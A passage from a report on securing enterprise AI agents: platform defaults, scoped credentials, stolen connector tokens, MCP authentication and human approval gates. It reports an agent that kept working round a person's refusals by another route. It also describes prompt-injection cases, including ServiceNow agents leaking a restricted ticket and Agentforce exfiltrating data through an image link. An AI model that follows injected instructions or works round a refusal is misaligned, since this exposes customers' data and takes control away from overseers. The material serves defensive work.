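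The retailer could reuse the permissions of the employee who scheduled the job. This links the run to a named person, but that employee is asleep when it runs and may have moved to another department since setting it up. Surapani and colleagues call it "authorization decay" when authority that was once valid becomes outdated before the token expires. Long-lived credentials make this worse. In Baron's survey, 33 per cent of respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials were renewed, and 9 per cent said rarely or never.

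Giving the agent its own identity works better here, provided that identity carries little authority by itself. The night agent's standing login could allow it only to list new complaints and request narrower tokens. For each complaint, a separate service would check the request and issue a token that covers one order, caps the refund at the purchase price, and expires after a few minutes. Surapani and colleagues recommend separating the login that identifies the program from the authority to act. An injected instruction in one email could then affect one order instead of 50,000.

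The customer can partly fill the gap the clerk leaves. Customers are entitled to ask about their own orders, so the service can refuse a token unless the order belongs to the account that sent the complaint. But customers cannot approve their own refunds, so that authority has to come from the retailer, for example through a rule that allows refunds of up to $50 for reported damage and names an employee responsible for the rule.

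Surapani and colleagues would go further and require a person to approve every payment afresh, so the night agent could only prepare refunds for approval in the morning. If the retailer lets small refunds run overnight, it accepts that some will be wrong and go unnoticed for several hours. It then needs to limit the night's total as well as each refund, because 400 refunds of $50 come to $20,000.

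## Default settings in agent-building platforms

An agent-building platform's default settings determine who can use a new agent, whose login its tools use and whether other agents can call it, until someone changes them. In the Kiro outage, someone had configured the engineer's role, but a default can give an agent too much access without anyone at the deploying company making a decision.

### Ten misconfigurations in Copilot Studio

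In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten misconfigurations that its security researchers "repeatedly see" in agents companies build with Copilot Studio, its low-code agent builder. The list has no counts, so it doesn't show which mistakes are most common. A later version adds ways to correct each one. The table groups the ten by cause. "Maker" is Microsoft's word for the person who builds an agent.

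| Cause | Misconfigurations | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing too widely | The whole company or a very large group can use the agent | A limit on how many people a maker can share an agent with |
| No authentication | Anyone with the link can use the agent | A rule that requires sign-in |
| The maker's own credentials | Tools run under the maker's login; passwords or keys appear in the agent's definition | A block on maker credentials; a protected store for keys |
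| Risky actions | Web requests that bypass connectors; emails to recipients the model chooses; MCP tools that nobody reviews; agents without instructions | Policies that restrict connectors and MCP tools; approved recipients; written instructions |
| Dormant or ownerless agents | Unused agents, connections and actions; agents whose owner has left | Regular checks of the inventory, followed by a new owner, quarantine or removal |

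In Microsoft's example, someone on the support team connects a help desk agent to a database of customer information through an MCP tool, then turns off sign-in because only colleagues are supposed to use the agent. This simple agent has more than half of the ten problems, and security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates one like it.

Copilot Studio's recommended settings use Microsoft Entra ID, the service that manages employees' logins. A maker who turns off sign-in by choosing "No authentication" gets a warning while building the agent and another when publishing it, but can still go ahead. An administrator can prevent this by requiring sign-in throughout an environment, which is a separate workspace with its own rules.

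The names of the administrator's options are confusing. According to Microsoft's documentation, "No authentication" lets makers choose any method, including none, while "Allow all supported authentication methods" blocks anonymous access. If a published agent breaks a new rule, it stops responding until its maker corrects the setting. Microsoft still labels the control a preview and says preview features aren't meant for production use.

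When the model chooses an email's recipient, injected text can influence the choice, so Microsoft recommends fixed recipients or approved domains. A list of approved domains would be of little use to the retailer, because its customers use many different mail providers. Its mail tool could instead take the address from the order record, so that the model doesn't choose the recipient. Adding instructions to an agent that has none is a weaker correction, because nothing forces the agent to follow them.

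Microsoft's searches for dormant agents flag any that have been unused for 30 days. An administrator has to ask the agent's owner whether the company still needs it before removing it, but if the owner has left, there may be nobody who knows.

### The maker's own credentials

Suppose a supervisor builds the refund agent in Copilot Studio and connects the payment tool with their own login. A clerk who joined yesterday can use the agent to issue any refund the supervisor could issue.

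Microsoft's descriptions of the default are hard to reconcile. In both versions of its list, Microsoft says that makers may use their own credentials because this "is the default setting of certain tools". In the later version, it adds that Copilot Studio's tools use the end user's credentials by default and that makers get a warning if they switch to their own, but it does not say which tools are exceptions. Microsoft is clearer in its documentation that makers can choose either kind of credentials unless an administrator removes one.

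Administrators waited almost a year longer than first announced for general availability of the block on maker credentials. HandsOnTek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* reproduces a notice that gave the date as 19 September 2025. Microsoft's roadmap (2026) lists that month as the start of a preview and moves general availability to August 2026. A later notice, which itelio reproduces, gives the date as 25 August. Both notices say the block is off by default, so it does not protect a company until someone turns it on.

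Turning on the block immediately switches every tool of every agent in the environment to the end user's credentials, and users have to sign in to each connected service. An agent that runs on a schedule or in the background fails because nobody is there to sign in, so the retailer's two o'clock agent would stop working.

The block applies to an environment or a group of environments, so the retailer could keep the night agent in a separate environment that still permits stored credentials. Few people should be able to build or use agents there. New Copilot Studio agents also receive their own Entra identity automatically, according to Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities*. This at least lets administrators see which agents exist and review their connector permissions.

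### A role that covered the whole account

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running agents. The commands in its starter toolkit create the resources an agent uses, including a store for its conversations and a role that sets its permissions. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit creates this role automatically if the integrator does not name an existing one.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the automatic role and published its findings on 8 April 2026, a date given in SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*. The role allowed an agent to do the following:

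- read and change the stored conversations of every agent in the account
- call every other agent
- start any code interpreter, a service that runs code for an agent
- download any container image, a package holding a program and its files, even if the program had nothing to do with agents.

An AWS permission specifies an action, such as downloading an image, and the resources it applies to. In place of specific resource names, the automatic role had an asterisk, a wildcard that matches everything of that type. The role therefore covered every agent's conversations and every image store in the account.

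An agent that was allowed to start a code interpreter could also use that interpreter's permissions, because code runs under the interpreter's role rather than the agent's. If the interpreter could read payroll files, for example, the agent could read them through it, even if the agent's own role gave no access to payroll. Someone who reviewed only the agent's role would therefore underestimate what the agent could do.

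Suppose the retailer has 12 agents in its AWS account and 40 repositories, which are stores for container images. The refund agent needs its own repository and its own conversations. For the repository, a wildcard role and a scoped role differ only in the last part of the resource name:

`repository/*`

`repository/bedrock-agentcore-refund-agent`

With the other permissions narrowed in the same way, the two roles compare as follows.

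| What the refund agent can reach | Wildcard role | Scoped role |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories it can download from | 40 | 1 |
| Agents whose conversations it can read | 12 | 1 |
| Other agents it can call | 11 | 0 |

The wildcard also covers resources that do not exist yet. If the retailer adds an agent for payroll questions next month, the refund agent can read its conversations from the first day. The scoped role avoids this, but the integrator has to choose the agent's name before creating the role, and someone has to edit the role whenever the agent needs another resource.

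Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied that the automatic roles did not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells agent security, separately told AWS in January 2026 that AgentCore's default role was too broad. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Zenity found the role's permissions unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September, AWS had narrowed them considerably, so that an agent with the default role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve passwords and keys from AWS's secrets store. AWS did not accept that there had been a vulnerability and called the behaviour "expected and documented".

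AWS's published template for such roles, in *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, still includes some broad permissions. It lets an agent that runs from a container image download images from every repository in its account and region. It also lets the agent obtain a token for a user by supplying that user's identifier, without proof from the sign-in service. AWS recommends that production deployments deny this second permission where a verified sign-in token is available. A company that copies the template unchanged would rely on its own software to check the user's identity.

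Companies that deployed agents before the summer of 2026 should inspect the roles in their accounts, because a new default may not change existing roles.

### Agents that can enlist other agents

Defaults can also expand what an agent can do by connecting it to other agents. ServiceNow sells software for handling IT tickets and other internal company requests, and its Now Assist product adds agents to this work. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, had found a way to make these agents act against their users.

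AppOmni traces the problem to three defaults. The available language models let agents discover one another, agents that a company publishes to the same chat channel automatically join the same team, and each published agent is visible to the rest of its team. An agent that can't finish a task alone can therefore pass part of it to another, often without the administrator knowing that the two are connected.

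In Costello's test, a user could submit tickets but not read other people's. This user submitted a ticket containing injected instructions. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent enlisted a second agent that could edit records, and the contents of a restricted ticket ended up where the first user could read them. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

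Now Assist agents run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, unless a company configures them differently, so both agents could use the administrator's access. The second agent had an editing tool that the first lacked, so limiting the first agent to reading tools would have given little protection.

TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* misleadingly describes malicious low-privileged agents recruiting more privileged ones. Both agents were standard ServiceNow products, and only the ticket was malicious.

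ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello also described it as expected behaviour, not a bug. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such behaviour. Its finding is a demonstration, and the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, lists it as risk research, not an incident.

Customers can correct the settings themselves. AppOmni recommends that tools for editing records or sending email run in supervised mode, where a person reviews each action first, and that each team of agents include only those needed for one kind of task. A ServiceNow setting that would force supervised tools to run without review is already off by default.

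Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* found that new agents in Copilot Studio let other agents in the same environment connect to them by default. This allows makers to reuse an email tool instead of rebuilding it for each agent. But if the tool uses its maker's credentials, a colleague with editing rights can connect another agent and send email from the maker's account. Zenity also found that these calls did not appear on the called agent's activity page, so its maker could not tell from that page that anyone was using it. Zenity advises makers to turn this setting off before they publish an agent.

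### Who is responsible for a default

AWS and ServiceNow both told the researchers, in effect, that their products behaved as designed and that customers are responsible for configuring them. That position is defensible. People use a starter kit to find out whether an idea works, and an integrator who has to write a detailed permission policy before the first test may give up. The vendor also can't know in advance which systems an agent will need. AWS says of deployments with AgentCore's newer command-line tool that "there isn't one least-privilege policy that applies to every project".

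Vendors can also offer separate environments for testing and production. Microsoft proposes a "green zone" of personal development environments where makers can experiment. A pipeline then certifies finished agents and moves them to production. If a company does this and the certification checks permissions, loose default settings in the testing environment do limited harm.

Trial settings can reach production. In several of the ten misconfigurations Microsoft describes, a maker turns off sign-in for a test, pastes in a key while fixing an error, or uses personal credentials for convenience, and the setting stays in force after publication. Microsoft's account is based on what its researchers have seen and does not establish how often this happens. The AgentCore findings also do not show how many companies used the default role for real work.

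Documentation is a poor safeguard against this. AWS added its warning only after Unit 42 had reported the problem, so earlier customers had set up their agents without it. Even now, an integrator who leaves out an option gets the automatic role and may not realise there is a role to replace. ServiceNow's automatic teams present a similar problem, since administrators are unlikely to look up a connection they don't know exists.

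Testing one agent does not normally require access to every other agent's conversations, and AWS eventually removed that access from the default. The change also weakens the argument that a starter kit needs broad access.

As vendors say, only the customer can write the final policy. But the vendor alone decides what an agent can do when the customer has made no choice, and it can change those defaults for every new customer at once. It makes sense to hold the vendor responsible for the default settings and the customer for any wider access it knowingly grants.

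### What safer defaults would cost

A safe default gives a new agent enough access for a first test and makes the integrator ask for more. The table applies this rule to the settings above.

| Setting | Safer default | Extra setup | What fails at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | The maker and named testers only | Choosing a user group before launch | Use by colleagues outside the group |
| Sign-in | Required, with exceptions only by an administrator | A request for each public agent | Anonymous use of public agents |
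| Tool credentials | The end user's | A sign-in for each connected service | Scheduled and background runs |
| Cloud role | The agent's own resources | Listing any further resources | Calls to resources missing from the list |
| Email and web requests | Fixed or approved destinations | Listing destinations or linking them to records | Messages to legitimate new addresses |
| MCP tools | Off until someone reviews them | A review of each tool | Tasks that need an unreviewed tool |
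| Calls between agents | Off, except for named pairs | A decision for each pair | Tasks that need another agent's tools |
| Unused agents | Suspension after a fixed period, with notice to the owner | A named owner who renews the agent | Jobs that run only rarely |

Setup takes time, but probably not much for most companies. If an engineer needs two hours to write and test a scoped role, the retailer's 12 agents would take 24 hours, or three working days. The sign-in prompts could take more time in the long run because they affect every user.

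Missing permissions are easier to find and fix than excess permissions. If the refund agent lacks access to the order database, the first test produces an error and someone fixes it. If the agent has access to 39 repositories it does not need, every test succeeds and nobody has a reason to look. A strict default therefore causes most of its problems early, when companies can see them, whereas a broad default seems harmless until an agent misuses the extra access.

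Strict defaults can still backfire if a maker whose agent keeps failing pastes in an administrator's key or grants the role every permission, which could be worse than the original default. Error messages should name the missing permission so that the maker can request only that one. Automated checks could also flag wildcard permissions before launch. AWS already checks agents' access controls with a tool called Greenlight, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls*.

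Vendors could keep a broad role for trials if it worked only with test data and expired after, say, 14 days. If an integrator forgot to replace the role, the agent would stop working, which is inconvenient but hard to overlook.

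## Tools, connectors and stored access tokens

An integrator who reviews the refund agent's tools one at a time will probably approve them all, because the agent needs each one to handle a complaint. But together, the tools give a stranger a way to get data out of the company. The stranger can send an email with an injected instruction that tells the agent to look up other people's names and addresses in the order system and include them in its reply.

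### Tools that are unsafe together

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) sorts these risks into six categories. The table applies the categories to the refund agent.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability–intent mismatch | The agent has more access than its job needs | The payment tool can also cancel subscriptions |
| Ambient authority leakage | The agent picks up logins from the environment it runs in | Its server also stores a key to the payroll system |
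| Indirect secret exposure | Secrets leak through logs or error messages | A failed payment call writes a key into a log |
| State persistence and propagation | A change affects later work | A bad edit to a reply template reaches every later customer |
| Prompt injection | The agent follows instructions in outside text | An email contains a fake refund policy |
| Composition and chaining | Acceptable steps cause harm in sequence | The agent reads one customer's order and sends it to another |

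Reviewers cannot find composition risks by checking each tool separately, because these risks depend on the whole set of tools. The programmer Simon Willison calls one combination of capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The refund agent has all three. Removing any one would block this route for stealing data, but the drawbacks differ widely depending on which is removed.

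| What the retailer takes away | Can an attacker still get another customer's data? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside email | No, if no other outside text reaches the agent | The agent can't handle complaints |
| Reading any order except the one in the complaint | No, the agent has nobody else's data | Very little |
| Sending messages | Only if a clerk sends a draft that contains it | A clerk's time for every reply |
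| Choosing the recipient | Yes, if the attacker is the customer who gets the reply | Very little |

The best single permission to remove is access to other customers' orders. Sending replies only to the address in the order record stops mail to strangers, but a hostile email may come from a customer who has their own order. The retailer should still restrict replies this way, because someone could write in another customer's name and ask for the reply to go to a different address.

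Splitting the three tools between three agents doesn't help if the agents can pass data to one another, as ServiceNow's could. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes checking, before deployment, how permissions combine across all of a company's agents.

Goel also ran a small experiment on an agent built with GPT-5.1, a model well behind the current leaders. It tested four risks, with ten runs without a defence and ten with one for each risk. In the composition test, a script that the agent ran leaked secrets every time, and a policy check stopped all of the leaks. Restricting the agent's tools and clearing secrets from its environment also brought unsafe runs to zero in their respective tests. A filter for hostile text only reduced unsafe runs from nine to five. A defence that fails one time in four could still pass all ten runs, so the zero results are encouraging but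 not conclusive.

### The Agentforce leak

An agent can leak data even if it has no email tool. In 2025 the security company Noma found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Strangers could add text to those records through a web form for sales enquiries. If an employee later asked the agent about an enquiry, the model could follow instructions in the text and put other customers' data in a link to an outside image. Loading the image would then send the data out. Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, classed the flaw as a lethal trifecta bug.

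Salesforce's list of trusted addresses should have blocked the request, but it included an expired domain that an attacker could have bought. Noma demonstrated the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10 and describes what attackers could have done with it.

Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing the trusted list on the agent's output. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to 28 July and the enforcement to 8 September. Both measures block the route for sending data out, but the agent still reads strangers' text alongside customer records, so the protection depends on the list containing only safe domains.

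### Access for one task at a time

Integrators usually choose an agent's tools at setup, and the agent then keeps them for every task. Surapani and colleagues attribute this to the value of an agent's flexibility, which tempts developers to grant broad access at the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub. With an older type of token that carries the "repo" scope, an agent that only has to summarise a bug report gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can change data in any repository the user can access.

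Agents also don't reliably pick the less privileged tool. The same paper cites a test of 11 agents on 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary over 30 per cent of the time.

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes issuing permissions afresh for each task. An agent gets a permission only if it passes three checks:

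- a fixed list of the most that agents in each department may hold
- a classifier, separate from the agent, that reads the request and predicts which permissions it needs
- rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading the company database and sending external email.

To test such a design, Noyan needed tasks whose required permissions were known. A language model that had not seen the list of 15 permissions invented 600 requests from staff in six departments of a fictional software company. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions needed to fulfil it. One reviewer then relabelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's labels. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.917 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The reviewer attributed ten of the 20 disagreements to human error and eight to the model, and could not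 settle the other two.

The invented requests also exposed mistakes in the invented company's policy. In 46 cases, a request needed a permission that its department was not allowed to have, though the work was usually reasonable. For example, finance staff had no access to the issue tracker. After Noyan revised the limits and the policy and generated the requests again, three cases remained. A real company could use the same exercise to find missing permissions before it enforces any limits.

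The July paper did not test whether the design works. Noyan did that in September, in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), using 500 of the requests to train a small classifier and 100 to test it. The study measured how much exposure each check removes compared with granting all 15 permissions, counting the riskiest permissions three times as much as the safest. Department limits alone removed 27.9 per cent of the exposure. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4 per cent, but 21 per cent of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed.

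The 84.4 per cent figure overstates the improvement because it counts wrongly removed permissions as a gain, so an agent with no permissions would score 100 per cent. Noyan had required in advance that fewer than 10 per cent of tasks lose a needed permission, and that average precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, reach at least 0.90. Neither the small classifier nor Claude Haiku 4.5, which Noyan tried in the same role, met both conditions at any of six settings.

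The rules against combining tools added no measurable benefit on top of the classifier. When Noyan switched the classifier off, the rules removed 11.5 to 13.6 per cent of the exposure in three departments but also blocked 6 to 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Rules about whole tools are too broad because they would stop the refund agent from answering customers at all. Limiting which order the agent can read would still let it reply.

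Results from synthetic requests may not carry over to real ones. A model wrote both the training and the test requests from the same company policy, so the classifier was never trained or tested on the half-finished messages and unwritten customs of a real office. The classifier also bases its decision on the opening request alone. An engineer's agent may start with a ticket and later need the code, and then it either stops or needs a way to request more access. If an attacker can influence the request, the classifier can grant too much access.

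The design can also run in an observe-only mode, which logs the calls it would normally refuse but lets them through. The retailer could start in this mode, although approved templates would still suit its refunds better.

### The life of a connector's token

Task-by-task access works only if the company controls when a token starts and stops working. With a connector, much of that control passes to another company. Suppose a supervisor at the retailer tries out an AI assistant that drafts weekly reports and connects it to a work email account.

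A consent screen lists the permissions the assistant requests, and the supervisor accepts them all. For a Google account, Google then issues that application an access token and a refresh token, according to Agarwal in *What the Vercel Context AI incident means for you*.

The assistant's vendor keeps both tokens on its own servers. The retailer can't inspect those servers and may not know that they hold anything belonging to it.

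The assistant presents the access token whenever it reads mail, and a thief who copies the token can usually do the same. The token's scope then limits the damage, but a token may have no useful limit, like the one in the PocketOS deletion.

Access tokens usually expire quickly, but the vendor can use the refresh token to get a new access token without asking the supervisor again. The assistant can keep its access this way for months after the supervisor goes back to writing the reports by hand. According to SecurityBrief UK, such connections often remain long after setup, largely unseen by central security teams.

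When the supervisor leaves, the retailer closes their email account, but that may not cancel keys the supervisor created in other systems. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes large companies where each team runs its own MCP servers and chooses how to authenticate callers, so someone has to contact every team to remove one former employee's access.

To revoke an assistant's access, someone has to cancel its token in the system that issued it. The token may remain valid after the assistant's application is deleted, its subscription ends, or the vendor closes the product.

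The retailer can limit how long these tokens last by requiring an administrator's approval for broad scopes, keeping a register of connections with a named owner for each, and cancelling any connection that nobody renews. It also needs to know where to revoke each token, and it can practise revoking them before an emergency.

### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, attackers used stolen connector tokens to take data from many companies at once. The tokens connected Drift, a website sales chat agent, to its customers' other systems, and Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored them. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that the attackers had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

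*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the thefts, describes how the attacker used the tokens to export customer data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Salesforce's core platform had no flaw to repair, because the tokens it accepted were valid. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

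At first, Salesloft indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connector and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google then revoked those tokens too. The software company Elastic found its Salesforce data untouched but one email account exposed. A company that had checked only its Salesforce connection would have missed the email exposure.

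The number of victims is uncertain. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, and later accounts often describe these as confirmed thefts. By September, The Hacker News (2025) had counted 22 companies that confirmed they were affected. That count leaves out any company that had not disclosed an impact or had not finished investigating.

How access was revoked also depended on the type of login. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to cancel each key themselves in the connected system. Workday learned of the problem on 23 August. It disconnected Drift and invalidated the app's tokens on its own side without waiting for the full findings.

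Salesloft said all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of network addresses. The malicious calls came from elsewhere, including the anonymising network Tor. A customer that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses could have refused those calls, even though the token was valid.

### Vercel and Context.ai

The token in the Vercel incident came from a product that Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had never bought. Context.ai launched the product, AI Office Suite, for consumers in June 2025, with agents that could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel's settings for its Google accounts appear to have allowed this.

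In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud environment. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware at Context.ai in about February. Context.ai hired a forensic firm, told one customer, and shut down both the environment and the product. The shutdown could not cancel any tokens the intruder had already copied. Context.ai concluded only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens before the shutdown.

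According to Vercel's (2026) security bulletin, the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account and moved from there into internal systems. These systems held customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and often include passwords and keys. The attacker decrypted the variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive".

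Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive" because of how they were set, but they can still contain keys and passwords. It told customers to replace any stored this way, and warned that deleting a project would not make a stolen key harmless. It has since introduced stronger defaults for environment variables. Vercel reported that a "limited subset" of customers was affected, and later a small number of further accounts, but gave no totals. It closed the incident on 16 October.

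Vercel says the incident originated with Context.ai, and Context.ai mentions Vercel's permissive settings. Both are right, but Vercel had the simpler remedy, which was to require an administrator's approval before an outside application got broad access to a work account. A review of Vercel's suppliers would not have found Context.ai, because Vercel was not its customer.

Neither breach required an agent to make a mistake. The vendors held the tokens so their products could act for customers, and the thieves used the tokens directly.

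### Approved lists of MCP servers

Companies can limit such connections by keeping a list of approved MCP servers and blocking the rest at a gateway. Before approving a server, they should find out how it checks who is calling. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,973 live servers on the public internet.

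| How the server authenticates callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which its owner had meant to be internal, exposed more than 5,000 customer records to anyone who connected. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* describes teams that also left out a login, saying their servers were meant to be internal.

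Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. In 114 of them, an unknown program could register with any return address, so an attacker who got a user to approve a sign-in could receive the resulting code. Servers can prevent this by accepting only approved return addresses. The sample leans towards weak servers because the researchers tested only those that let programs register automatically and had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls.

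*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8 per cent of 414 servers lacked OAuth. Some of these may have used fixed keys, so the share that were open could be lower. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues, counting all servers without OAuth, would be about 70 per cent.

Whether an MCP server requires a login seems to depend more on its hosting platform than on its developer. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) reached 56 servers hosted by Smithery, a commercial platform that puts a login in front of every server, and found none that were open without one. Of 20 servers from MCP's official registry, all hosted elsewhere, seven were open. The sample is small, and careful developers may prefer Smithery, but the platform's default is the most likely explanation for the difference.

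A login requirement can also hinder the review of a server. A server's tool descriptions become part of the model's input, so a hostile server can hide injected instructions in them. If the server requires a login, a scanner without credentials cannot read those descriptions. Sohail could scan only the seven servers that required no login, and found nothing malicious in them. An integrator who wants to inspect a login-protected server before approving it therefore needs a test account that holds no real data.

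Approved lists go out of date quickly. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one scan, and 41.6 per cent of them had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy without security review, though some of the servers may have been short-lived tests or temporarily offline. Sohail tried 179 registry listings, and only 76 led to a server that responded.

A server can also stay online and change its tools after approval. Each entry on the list should record the server's owner, its login method and the exact tool descriptions the reviewer read. The gateway should block the server when those descriptions change. Someone also has to check from time to time that the same organisation still owns the domain, because the address on Salesforce's trusted list looked no different after its registration lapsed.

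## Human approval and reversible actions

An agent with a narrow role and a short-lived token can still pay a refund the company doesn't owe. Companies often deal with this risk by having a person approve certain actions before they run. This helps only if the right actions require approval and the person reads the requests.

### How an approval gate works

If the retailer wants a supervisor to approve large or unusual refunds, its software has to recognise such a refund, hold it, show the supervisor a request and act on the answer.

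*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order for the rules. Deny rules first block the most dangerous actions, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on everything else. How an action is sorted depends on whether someone can undo it and how much damage it could do.

A more detailed trigger can depend on the circumstances of each call. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes one from a work-order system with 85 tools. Each tool has a base risk level from 0 (low) to 3 (critical). The system adds a level if the call affects more than ten records, another if it is a batch of more than five items, and another if it can't be undone. It subtracts a level if the call affects a single record and another if it stays within one store. A call with a final level of 2 or more needs approval. The table applies these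 rules to three requests, with base levels chosen for illustration.

| Request | Base | Added | Subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refund | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, runs |
| 50 refunds in one batch | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3, needs approval |
| Deleting one store's live database | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1, runs |

The third result is dangerous because deleting one database counts as a small action. The second also has a gap, since an agent that sends the 50 refunds as separate calls scores 0 on each. Pan and Hou's design also lets an integrator mark a tool as always needing approval, and 20 of the 85 tools are marked this way. Any tool that can destroy live data belongs in that group, whatever its score. Over four weeks and 1,247 calls that changed data, the system raised the risk level unnecessarily 23 times. That figure doesn't measure how often the scoring misses a harmful call.

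Users can often change the approval trigger after the integrator has set it. In Claude Code, they can write rules that exempt commands from approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026. Many of these rules allow an entire scripting language, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A company that relies on approval has to lock these settings centrally.

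The supervisor also needs to see what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that many products show the raw command, which non-technical users usually can't judge. The retailer's supervisor should see "Refund $300 on an order that cost $60" instead of a function name and two numbers.

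Better wording on approval screens has limits. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested screens that state an action's consequences, with 20 participants for each design. Automatic checks alone cut the unsafe effects that went through by roughly 40 percentage points, but stating the consequences brought no improvement for violations that depended on several intermediate steps. The paper suggests sending a person the cases that the automatic check can't decide, with a note of what evidence is missing.

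After approval, the system has to run exactly the call that the supervisor saw. If the agent writes the call again, the amount or the order number may change. Pan and Hou's system saves the complete call when it holds it for approval and later runs the saved version. The order may have changed in the meantime, for example because a colleague has already refunded it by phone, so the payment system should check the order again before it pays. Each call that changes data also carries a key, so that repeating the call within 24 hours returns the first result instead of paying twice.

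If nobody answers the approval request, the refund should not go through. In Pan and Hou's system, the agent can continue with other tasks while it waits. The retailer should still set an expiry time and name a second approver, since an unanswered request leaves a customer waiting.

An agent may also look for another way to do something after a person refuses it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent continued by another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the boundary set by those refusals. If the supervisor refuses a $300 refund, the payment system should also stop the agent from issuing two $150 refunds on the same order.

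### Approval tiers

Sending an internal message and making a large payment call for different kinds of approval. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes three approval tiers and a group of actions that the agent can't request at all.

| Tier | Who decides | Mouzouni's example | For the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The agent | Drafting a document | Reading the order in a complaint |
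| Soft approval | The user, in the agent's own interface | Sending an internal message | A refund of $60 |
| Strong approval | A person, through a separate channel with a second proof of identity | Signing a contract | A refund of $5,000 |
| Excluded | A person working without the agent | Dismissing an employee | Changing the refund limits |

Strong approval requires a channel outside the agent's execution environment that the agent cannot read or write to. The approver must also authenticate separately, for instance with a fingerprint. Otherwise, an agent that can operate the approver's screen might approve its own request.

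Mouzouni compared these conditions with the public documentation of four enterprise platforms. All four offer some form of human approval, but each delivers it within the agent's own execution or conversation channel. None requires separate authentication for the approval.

| Platform | How the answer reaches the agent |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | The person replies by email, and the reply becomes data that later steps can read |
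| Salesforce Agentforce | A person joins the conversation that the agent's own software manages |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | The confirmation returns in the same session as the agent's request |
| Google Vertex AI | The agent's session both creates and uses the confirmation |

These differences are in design, and the survey does not show that anyone has forged an approval on any of the four. An agent may be able to read a supervisor's emailed answer without being able to write one. Mouzouni credits AWS with the strongest separation of the four because its AgentCore policies run outside the agent's code. However, those policies can only allow or refuse a call, not send it to a person. The proposed alternative is a prototype that Mouzouni tested on eight invented documents, not in a company.

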